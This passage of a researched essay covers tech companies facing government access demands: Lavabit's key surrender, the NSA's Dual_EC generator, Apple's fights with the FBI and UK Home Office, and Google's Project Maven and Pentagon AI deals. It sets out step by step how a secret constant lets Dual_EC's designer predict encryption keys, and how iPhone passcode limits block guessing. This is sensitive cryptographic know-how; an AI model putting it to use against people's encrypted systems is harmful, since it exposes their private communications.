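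Levison did not comply, and on 16 July the government obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected connections to Lavabit's servers. After a court hearing that day, he let the FBI install its recording device, but the traffic it copied was encrypted and useless without the keys. Lavabit had more than 400,000 users. It had only five pairs of keys, one for each method its customers' mail programs used to connect (Agee 2014, *In re Under Seal*). Anyone with one of the private keys could impersonate the server or read all traffic, including passwords, from customers who connected by the corresponding method.

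The government promised to collect only the metadata of its one target, and the judge found that reasonable. Levison wanted a technical guarantee. He offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after sixty days or when his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data immediately and could not check his work. In Democracy Now!'s *Lavabit Founder* (2014), Levison said officials had rejected every compromise that would have kept them within the order. His offer is weak evidence for that claim, since it would have left investigators waiting two months for information about a man who was then a fugitive.

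On 1 August the judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys. He supplied eleven pages of mostly illegible characters in four-point type. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison gave up the keys in usable form and closed Lavabit. He could not tell his customers why, and wrote only that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people".

On appeal, Levison argued that the law on metadata did not entitle the government to his keys. In April 2014 the judges refused to consider this argument because he had not made it in the lower court, where he had said only that handing over the keys would compromise all his network's secure communications. Levison blamed the rushed proceedings. He had attended the first hearing without a lawyer, and he said the judge had issued the contempt order before his new lawyer could object. The appeal court thought he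 had had enough chances to raise the argument, so it never decided whether the government can demand a key that opens every user's email.

Levison kept the FBI from using the keys on any new messages by closing the business he had spent nearly ten years building. Investigators had already lost six weeks of data. A company with thousands of employees and outside shareholders would find that kind of refusal much harder.

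### A random-number generator with a hidden key

The NSA also obtained access without ordering a company to hand anything over. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so a computer gathers a little physical randomness and uses a formula to turn it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. The NSA supplied one such formula, Dual_EC, and in 2006 the government's standards agency, NIST, approved it as one of four.

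The formula uses two fixed constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a whole number to get another point, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. In each round it calculates:

output = x(*sQ*)

next state = x(*sP*)

Here x(…) means the first coordinate of a point. The generator drops 16 of the output's 256 bits and releases the rest. Without further information, an observer who sees the output cannot find the state. But suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the attack, which goes like this:

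1. The attacker sees one output, such as a random number that a website sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection.
2. He tries all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possibilities for the missing bits. One of them gives the point *sQ*.
3. He multiplies that point by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, he now has the point from which the generator takes its next state.
4. From that state he can calculate every later output, including the secret keys for the connection.

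Nobody outside the NSA is known to have *d*, so Bernstein (who had sued over the export rules in the 1990s) and his colleagues tested the attack by putting their own constants into four software packages. With sixteen processors, they took under three seconds to break a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a toolkit from the security company RSA. Another version took up to 64 minutes.

Experts had suspected the problem for years. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the standards committee where *Q* came from. The colleague replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. If so, that private key would be the secret an attacker needs. He added that the NSA had vetoed a safer way of generating *Q* and that he could not discuss that method publicly. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at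 a conference in August 2007. NIST kept the formula, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Its standard let users generate their own constants, but products that used them could not get government certification.

Anyone could see that the Data Encryption Standard's key was short, and every government rich enough to build a search machine could take advantage of it. The weakness in Dual_EC was useful only to whoever held *d*, which made it more attractive to the NSA, but the advantage depended on nobody changing the constants. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which made firewalls, disclosed unauthorised code in its products. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual_EC, which could let whoever had chosen the new *Q* decrypt customers' traffic.

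### RSA's ten million dollars

Dual_EC was slow and slightly biased, so few engineers had a reason to choose it. RSA nevertheless made it the default in BSAFE. Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, citing two sources, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. RSA had helped lead the campaign against the Clipper chip in the 1990s.

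RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed. In the statement, quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA said it had chosen Dual_EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption. *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (ASIS, 2014) reports that the chairman added in February 2014 that RSA's work with the agency had been public for nearly a decade.

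These statements deny bad intent but not the payment. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled RSA, which could easily have happened in 2004. It is harder to excuse RSA for continuing to ship Dual_EC as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, notes that RSA stopped only in September 2013. RSA explained that it had relied on NIST to judge the concerns, but NIST had itself relied on the NSA.

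That month the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the formula in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. That innocent explanation doesn't fit well with the NSA paying a company to make the formula the default for its customers.

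NIST advised against using Dual_EC as soon as the reports appeared, and it also reviewed how it made standards. In April 2014 it removed Dual_EC from the draft of a new standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST 2014). The final version followed in 2015. Critics had made a mathematical case for withdrawing Dual_EC in 2007 that turned out to be right, but NIST acted only after a leak in 2013 forced the issue.

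### Oversight behind closed doors

The government defended the surveillance by saying that all three branches had approved it. In a 2014 statement on the Yahoo papers, the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that two courts had found the orders lawful and that Congress had since added protections. The 2008 Act requires the surveillance court to approve the rules for choosing targets and limiting what agencies keep about Americans. It also requires a judge, not just the attorney general, to find that an American targeted abroad is a foreign power, its agent, or its officer or employee. The earlier law, which Yahoo challenged, required officials to report to Congress twice a year on whether they were following its procedures.

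This is a reasonable defence of the programme after 2008, though the court approves general procedures and does not review each foreign target. It doesn't cover the first years after 2001, when the surveillance relied on the president's authorisation and only a few members of Congress knew about it. The people under surveillance also couldn't easily challenge it in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the 2008 Act because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had listened to them.

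The defence was weakest for the bulk collection of telephone records, the subject of Snowden's first disclosure in June 2013. The law allowed the FBI to demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the surveillance court had secretly accepted that this could include records of nearly every American's calls. Once the programme was public, a federal appeal court heard both sides and ruled in May 2015 that Congress had not authorised it. In 2014 the government's own privacy board found that the telephone records had made no concrete difference to any terrorism investigation it examined, but that surveillance under the 2008 Act was valuable and, at its core, lawful.

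### What changed after 2013

Companies that had been silent now faced questions from customers, many of them abroad, about what they had handed over. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish the number of secret demands they received. A settlement in January 2014 let companies report the demands in bands of 1,000, or in bands of 250 if they combined every kind of national security demand in one total. They had to wait six months to report most surveillance orders, and two years to report the first order involving a new product. Regular transparency reports, which Google had pioneered in 2010, became common across the industry. Twitter thought the bands too vague and sued for the right to publish exact figures, but eventually lost.

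Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. It ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records. The companies now kept the records, and officials had to request those linked to a specific person, account or device. The Act also wrote the reporting bands into law and required the government to release important rulings of the surveillance court where possible. It set up a panel of outside lawyers whom the judges could invite to argue the other side, which Yahoo had had to do alone and without seeing the evidence. The Act largely preserved the surveillance that Yahoo had challenged.

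The companies could change their own products without waiting for Congress. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres abroad. Google hurried to finish encrypting its links. Yahoo also encrypted its links and made encryption the default for its webmail. More websites adopted forward secrecy, which uses a fresh key for each connection, so that someone who records traffic and later obtains the server's main key still cannot read it.

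These measures protected messages from someone tapping a cable, but not from an order like the ones Yahoo received, because the company still held a copy it could read. A company could avoid holding a readable copy only by designing a product it could not open. In September 2014 Apple announced that it could no longer unlock iPhones running its newest software for the police, even if they had a warrant.

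## Apple's refusals to the FBI and the British government, 2016–2026

Once Apple could no longer unlock its newest iPhones, the police could get into them only if Apple changed the software. In 2016 the American government demanded such a change in open court, for a single phone. The British government made a secret demand in 2025, and the first version reportedly covered customers' cloud storage worldwide. Apple fought both demands and never had to write the software the FBI wanted, but it stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new customers in Britain.

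### One locked phone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police the same day. They had destroyed their personal phones, but the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that belonged to Farook's employer, the county, which agreed to a search. Apple gave the FBI the phone's iCloud backups, but the latest was more than six weeks old. The phone might have backed itself up again on a familiar wireless network, but the county had prevented this by resetting the iCloud password at the FBI's request. James Comey, the FBI's director, later told Congress that the reset was a mistake.

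An iPhone encrypts its contents with a key that it computes from the owner's passcode and a number built into its processor. Investigators therefore couldn't copy the data and guess the passcode on a faster computer. They had to guess on the phone, which took about 80 milliseconds (0.08 seconds) per try:

| Passcode | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
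| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 22 hours |
| Six lower-case letters or digits | 2.2 billion | 5½ years |

A short passcode was safe only because the phone's software limited guessing. It made the user type each guess by hand, imposed waits of up to an hour after repeated mistakes, and could make the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI get around these limits by supplying software that would erase nothing, add no waits and accept guesses from a computer. The FBI couldn't install its own version because an iPhone runs only system software with Apple's digital signature. The order let Apple restrict the software to Farook's phone and keep it on Apple's premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely.

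### The All Writs Act

The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on the company was and whether the government needed its help.

Prosecutors argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because it had written the software blocking a lawful search. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, a small amount of work for a company with annual revenue of $234 billion. The government also pointed out that Apple had obeyed at least 70 earlier orders to extract data from older iPhones.

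Apple answered that no court had ever used the Act to make a company write software that weakened its own product. Congress had exempted companies like Apple from the 1994 wiretap law and had not passed a later proposal to include them, so Apple argued that a judge should not impose the duty instead. Apple also cited the rulings from the 1990s that code is speech, and argued that the First Amendment forbids the government from forcing a company to write it. Its practical objection was that similar requests would follow for other phones. That was hard to deny, since the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, said that month that he had 175 locked iPhones waiting.

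In their brief of 10 March, prosecutors wrote that if Apple did not want to write the software, they could demand its source code and signing key. They cited the order that had made Lavabit surrender its keys.

Apple could answer the government in public because the Justice Department filed openly, although Apple had asked it to file under seal, according to the *New York Times*. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers within hours. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and many others filed briefs on Apple's side. In a Pew survey that February, however, 51 per cent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent said it should not.

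On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, refused a similar request in a drug case. He held that the Act could not give the government a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. The request was easier to meet than the one in California, because the phone ran older software that Apple could get past without writing anything new. A magistrate's ruling does not bind other courts. Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the appeal in April when somebody gave them the passcode.

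### The FBI finds another way in

On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later it reported success and dropped the case. The method reportedly cost about $900,000. CBS News reported that investigators had so far found nothing of real significance on the phone. No higher court decided whether the Act could make a company rewrite its product.

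In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on whether the FBI had told Congress and the court the truth when it said it could not open the phone without Apple. He found that the statements were accurate when officials made them, but that the FBI had not first tried every option. The unit in charge of the phone had not properly consulted a neighbouring unit that handled classified hacking tools. The head of that unit asked his contractors for help only around the time prosecutors went to court, and one was about 90 per cent of the way to a solution.

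The head of the first unit was unhappy when the contractor succeeded, because the case against Apple could no longer go ahead. A senior FBI official told the inspector general she had worried that some colleagues did not want to find a technical solution. This undermines the claim that Apple's help was necessary, on which the order depended. It doesn't prove that the bureau staged the dispute, and the inspector general did not accuse it of that.

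A cheaper method may also have existed. In September 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, unlocked an iPhone 5c with parts costing less than $100. He copied the phone's memory chip and restored the copy after every few guesses, which reset the count of wrong tries. Comey had said in March that this technique did not work.

### Keys under doormats

Fifteen computer scientists had set out the technical case against built-in police access in July 2015, in *Keys Under Doormats*. Several of them, including Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and Matt Blaze, had written the 1997 report against key recovery. They made three main arguments:

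1. Access would reverse good practice such as forward secrecy, because somebody would have to keep each connection's key or have another way to recover it.
2. Access would add complexity, which is where most security flaws come from. Engineers would also struggle to test a feature whose use is secret.
3. Whoever held the access keys would become a target. One thief could then obtain what would otherwise take millions of separate break-ins.

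They also asked which governments would get access. A company that opened its product to the American or British government would find it hard to refuse the Chinese government.

Vance gave law enforcement's best reply in a report that November. Until September 2014 Apple had been able to open locked iPhones for police with a warrant, and he knew of no evidence that criminals had ever exploited this. His office had since failed to get into 111 phones. The old system had worked for years and required police to have the phone in their hands, whereas the computer scientists were mostly discussing messages in transit. Apple already guards a signing key whose theft would be a disaster, so the tool demanded in the 2016 order would not have been its first such secret. But police across the country would have used the tool constantly, and each use would have been another chance for it to leak or for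 someone to sign the wrong file.

In a 2018 essay, two senior technical specialists at Britain's GCHQ warned that police would hack devices if they had no lawful access, which conflicts with the demand that governments disclose the flaws they find (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*). The FBI, for example, bought a way into Farook's phone and never explained it to Apple, saying that it had not acquired the technical details. Police also argue that child abusers benefit when a company cannot examine what it stores. Apple tried to meet that objection in 2021 with a plan to check photographs on the customer's own device, but shelved it in 2022 after criticism.

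These replies are reasonable arguments for access to a phone that police have seized with a warrant. They are much weaker for cloud storage, where the same means of access would work remotely on millions of accounts.

### What Britain could demand

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company, in Britain or abroad, a technical capability notice, which can require it to keep the ability to remove encryption it applied itself. Before giving a notice, the home secretary must consult the company, consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and get approval from a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. Reading a customer's data requires a separate warrant. The company must keep secret both the notice's existence and what it requires.

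Apple normally keeps the keys to iCloud backups in its data centres, so it could give the FBI Farook's old backups. At the end of 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which the keys to most iCloud data exist only on the customer's devices. If police bring a warrant for that data, Apple can hand over only an encrypted copy. To provide a readable copy, it would have to redesign the feature or withdraw it.

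### The first notice

The *Washington Post* reported on 7 February 2025 that the home secretary had served a notice on Apple in January. According to the article, the notice demanded a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. Apple could not confirm the report. Later in February, it announced that it could "no longer offer" Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, without saying why.

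Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. Lawyers for the home secretary wanted the hearing left off the public court list, which would have hidden the case's existence. The tribunal refused, calling that "a truly extraordinary step" in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025). On 7 April it also rejected her request to conceal the parties' names and the subject of the claim. By then, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had brought their own claim with two individuals.

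The government still would not admit that the notice existed, so the tribunal planned to hear much of both cases on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*. Lawyers would have argued in public about whether such a notice, if it existed, was lawful.

American politicians were free to object publicly. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that forcing a company to open Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump told *The Spectator* that he had told the British prime minister "you can't do this". The United States also had a legal argument, because its data-sharing agreement with Britain forbids each country from intentionally targeting the other's people.

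In July a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data.

### The second notice

On 1 October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September covering only British users. A Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, dates the second order to July. If that means July 2026, the date is later than the *Financial Times* report. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that the public does not know whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

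The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that October because of "a change of circumstances". Apple began a second claim in July 2026. It has not explained the nine-month gap, and the secrecy duty may prevent it from doing so.

In a separate case in February 2026, the information commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, upheld the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny to a member of the public that it held information about a notice to Apple (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

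### The judgment of 19 November 2026

Nine months later the tribunal reached the opposite result in its own proceedings. The judgment of Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) states publicly that the home secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice. She had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. Her lawyer said that if the government dropped its policy, hostile actors could work out which companies were under such notices.

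That argument has some merit in general, because a criminal could avoid any service known to be under a notice. A policy of silence also works only if officials apply it every time, even when there is nothing to hide. But the judges found that the government had broken its own policy. *The Times* and the *Financial Times* had cited official sources, and the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised the briefings. The Home Office said its leak inquiries had found no source, but gave the tribunal no details. It had also permitted Apple to brief the American attorney general, the vice president and their staff, though not Congress.

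The tribunal's judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the British government's encryption notice to Apple. They observed that a person could find out about it by asking Google's chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

British judges usually defer to ministers on national security. In 2025 the tribunal said it was bound to accept the home secretary's assessment unless that assessment was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) praises the judges for testing her claims against the evidence this time. One obvious gap was that she had produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm. The ruling is still narrow, because it depended on leaks and on an American government willing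 to talk. A smaller company whose notice never reached the newspapers could not use the same argument.

The text of the notice remains secret, along with much of the evidence and two further judgments that the tribunal issued the same day. Apple is allowed to read only one of those judgments. The judges accepted that publishing everything would damage national security, and will decide later which details can be made public.

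The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple challenges the notice on five grounds, two of which the tribunal can decide entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Apple also disputes that the home secretary consulted it properly, and argues that the notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government could still avoid a ruling by withdrawing the notice or settling, as American officials avoided one in 2016.

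### What Apple kept and British customers lost

Apple says it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. Nothing public contradicts this, and customers elsewhere can still turn on Advanced Data Protection. But after the ruling, the government said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators. By that description, withdrawing the feature gave the government much of what it wanted. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied.

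New British customers can no longer get end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of iCloud data, including backups, photographs and notes. Fifteen other kinds, such as health data and saved passwords, still have it by default. Apple says iMessage is unaffected, which is true of messages in transit, but an ordinary iCloud backup includes a key to the customer's stored messages, so Apple can open those too. Police with a warrant can now obtain the data Apple can open, and a hacker who got into Apple's systems might as well.

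Customers who turned the feature on before February 2025 still have it. Apple has said they will have to switch it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the company had set no deadline by late November 2026. These accounts are probably the main thing the second notice could still change in practice, though only someone who has read the notice can be sure.

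Apple's wealth helped in both disputes. The company could pay for years of litigation and withdraw one optional feature from one country without much harm to its business. The owner of Lavabit had to shut his whole company to achieve something similar. But wealth can't explain why Apple did better in 2016 than in 2025, since it was richer in 2025.

Apple's product design helped it more against the FBI than against the British government. Apple could not open Farook's phone with its existing tools, so the FBI needed a new and legally doubtful kind of order. Apple had complied with orders to open older phones. Apple designed its cloud storage the same way, so it had no readable data to hand over, but the British law was written for that situation and let ministers target the design itself. Orenstein had refused to find such a power in a general statute from 1789, whereas Parliament had granted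 one explicitly. The remaining dispute in Britain is about how far that power extends.

The British government seems to have given up its claim to Americans' data only because the White House objected, and Apple could not have counted on that support if it had been a British company. The support did not extend to British customers. When the *Financial Times* revealed the second notice, two senior British figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it.

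## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and its later return to military work

Apple's executives led its fights with the FBI and the British government, but at Google in 2018 it was employees who opposed their executives' decision to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Thousands signed a letter, about a dozen resigned, and the company gave up its part in the programme. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks despite a second protest.

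### A small contract with large prospects

American drones record enormous amounts of video, which Air Force analysts search for possible targets. Maven used machine learning to label vehicles, buildings and other objects in the footage and track their movements. Google won part of this work in September 2017. It presented the deal as small and "non-offensive", according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), and said it was supplying open-source software to flag images for human review.

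Besides providing free software, Google's engineers worked with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, according to internal documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). A Google team also visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would test the product.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. But Google's defence sales team wrote in an email that the company's share was $15 million over eighteen months, out of a total of $25–30 million, and that they expected spending to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept took the $250 million as Google's future revenue, though the wording could also mean the budget of the whole programme. The sales team also linked Maven to a much larger deal, apparently a Pentagon cloud contract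 worth $10 billion over ten years.

Google had kept its role quiet by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. A member of the sales team warned that the news would "eventually get out" and suggested announcing it first. Google did not announce it, and journalists revealed the contract in March 2018.

### The letter to Pichai

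By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They included dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The letter, reproduced in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

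Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees replied in their letter that the military could easily use it to help with such tasks once Google delivered it. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent".

The number of signatures eventually passed 4,000. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes a Gizmodo report that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. This left nine more months of work on Maven, but the employees had won most of their first demand.

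### What the AI principles ruled out

Google answered the second demand that June with a set of AI principles. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so. It also ruled out technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

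This policy was narrower than the one the letter had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" were also open to interpretation. A system that sorts video can help someone aim a missile without having that as its main purpose, so a lawyer might have been able to argue that the rules allowed Maven itself.

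According to Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), the principles still led Google to drop its bid for the $10 billion cloud contract that year. Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, until 2026.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon kept the programme going. One month after the news broke, it gave Maven another $100 million. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) published an email about the handover from Kent Walker, a senior Google executive. According to the email, an unnamed technology company would take over Google's work on image-recognition software for Maven and rent Google's ordinary cloud computers to run some of it. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

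Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence customers, took over Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The article values Palantir's stake in the programme at $13 billion but does not break down the figure. Google's withdrawal changed who did the work and who profited from it, but there is little sign that it changed how the military used drones.

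Officials remembered the episode for years. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that the Pentagon learned it could not build its AI strategy on cooperation that "might evaporate under internal pressure", and that this prepared the way for a more coercive approach. That is a lawyer's interpretation, made eight years later. A *New York Times* report from March 2026, which Turner quotes, is better evidence. It said some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of its 2018 withdrawal, and some in the administration worried that the company might "bow out again".

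In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide Israel with data centres and cloud services in a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. If Google's staff rebelled against Nimbus, the company would have to break the contract to respond as it did to the Maven letter.

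### Who should decide?

Bob Work, who had started Maven as deputy defence secretary, said he was "alarmed" by Google's withdrawal. He granted that Maven's analysis "might wind up with us taking a shot", but said in Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official Alarmed About Google Retreat From AI Plan* (2018) that it could easily save lives too, perhaps by preventing a terrorist attack or stopping American forces from hitting the wrong people. He argued that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves" by refusing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*, he added that the Pentagon had deliberately begun with "the absolute least objectionable thing".

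Work also complained that Google's ventures in China indirectly helped the Chinese military. General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American officer, made the same charge to the Senate in March 2019, and President Trump repeated it on Twitter.

These complaints rest on the argument that in a democracy the elected government, rather than Google's unelected engineers, should decide how to defend the country. The letter went further than individual refusal because its signatories wanted a policy that would also bind colleagues who were happy to do military work.

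The employees based their case on responsibility for what they made, writing that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, as saying that people working on general-purpose technology had not expected to work for a defence contractor. Google had also hidden the contract, so most employees could not object before the work began.

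Both sides have a point, but the claim that Google's employees were making defence policy is overstated. They influenced what Google would sell, and the Pentagon bought the same thing from other companies. Google also completed its contract, so it did not cut off troops who were using the system. Work's objection would be much stronger against staff at the only company able to supply something the military urgently needed, or against a supplier that stopped in the middle of a war.

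### Google removes the pledge

The four banned applications were still listed on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, but were gone by 4 February. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology used as widely as mobile phones, and that international bodies had published standards companies could follow. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments that shared democratic values working together to support national security.

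The post did not mention the promises Google was dropping. Competition with China is a reason to work with the American military, but it hardly explains why Google needed to remove a ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

In place of the list, Google said it would stay consistent with international law and human rights and would judge each project by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The 2018 principles had applied a similar test to AI projects in general, but they ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, whatever the benefits. Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later. He adds that Hassabis nevertheless told staff the principles had not changed.

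### Back to the Pentagon

Google's return to large defence contracts had begun before it changed the principles:

| Date | What Google agreed to supply |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Cloud services, as one of several companies sharing a $9 billion contract |
| 2025 | AI tools, under a contract worth up to $200 million |
| December 2025 | Its Gemini chatbot, for the Pentagon's new GenAI.mil service |
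| March 2026 | Gemini agents, which carry out tasks for users, for a workforce of three million on unclassified systems |
| April 2026 | Gemini on classified networks, for "any lawful government purpose" |

The last agreement went furthest because it covers classified networks, which the military uses to plan missions and choose targets. The contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But people familiar with the terms told the Financial Times (*Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*) that Google has no veto over the government's decisions. The government can also ask the company to adjust its safety settings and filters. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by Nolan, thought Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He found the terms more permissive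 than those OpenAI had published from its own Pentagon deal.

Google had thus signed away two of the freedoms that make up safety-relevant autonomy: the freedom to refuse uses it judges unsafe and the freedom to keep protections in its product. It also could not easily check how the Pentagon used the system, because classified networks are cut off from the internet.

Google did turn down one military project, withdrawing in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the competition. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google set up several such review processes in 2018 after the protest, and this review is probably due in part to them.

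The contrast between the two decisions fits a distinction in both the old and new versions of Google's principles. Under both, Google was to consider whether it was building something specially for a customer or selling a general-purpose tool. The distinction makes sense for a product with one obvious use, but it is a poor guide to a model like Gemini, which a customer can use for almost any task without further help from Google.

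### The second protest

In February, before Google signed the classified deal, about 250 employees petitioned Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to stop it. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over similar terms.

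Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page alternative, with binding limits and a review body that would advise Dean and Pichai privately. A yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any decision that overrode the body's advice. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but by Turner's account they never did.

On 27 April more than 560 employees, including over twenty directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The next day Walker told staff that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, but by then the organisers had shifted to asking for more transparency and oversight.

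Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left in August, though nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over the American and Israeli contracts. The BBC found other DeepMind staff who had recently resigned or were about to.

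The staff who left Google could explain themselves publicly, unlike Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944 under a promise of silence. Breese reported on 6 November that Liguori's campaign had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The Pentagon contract remained in place.

### How staff lost their leverage

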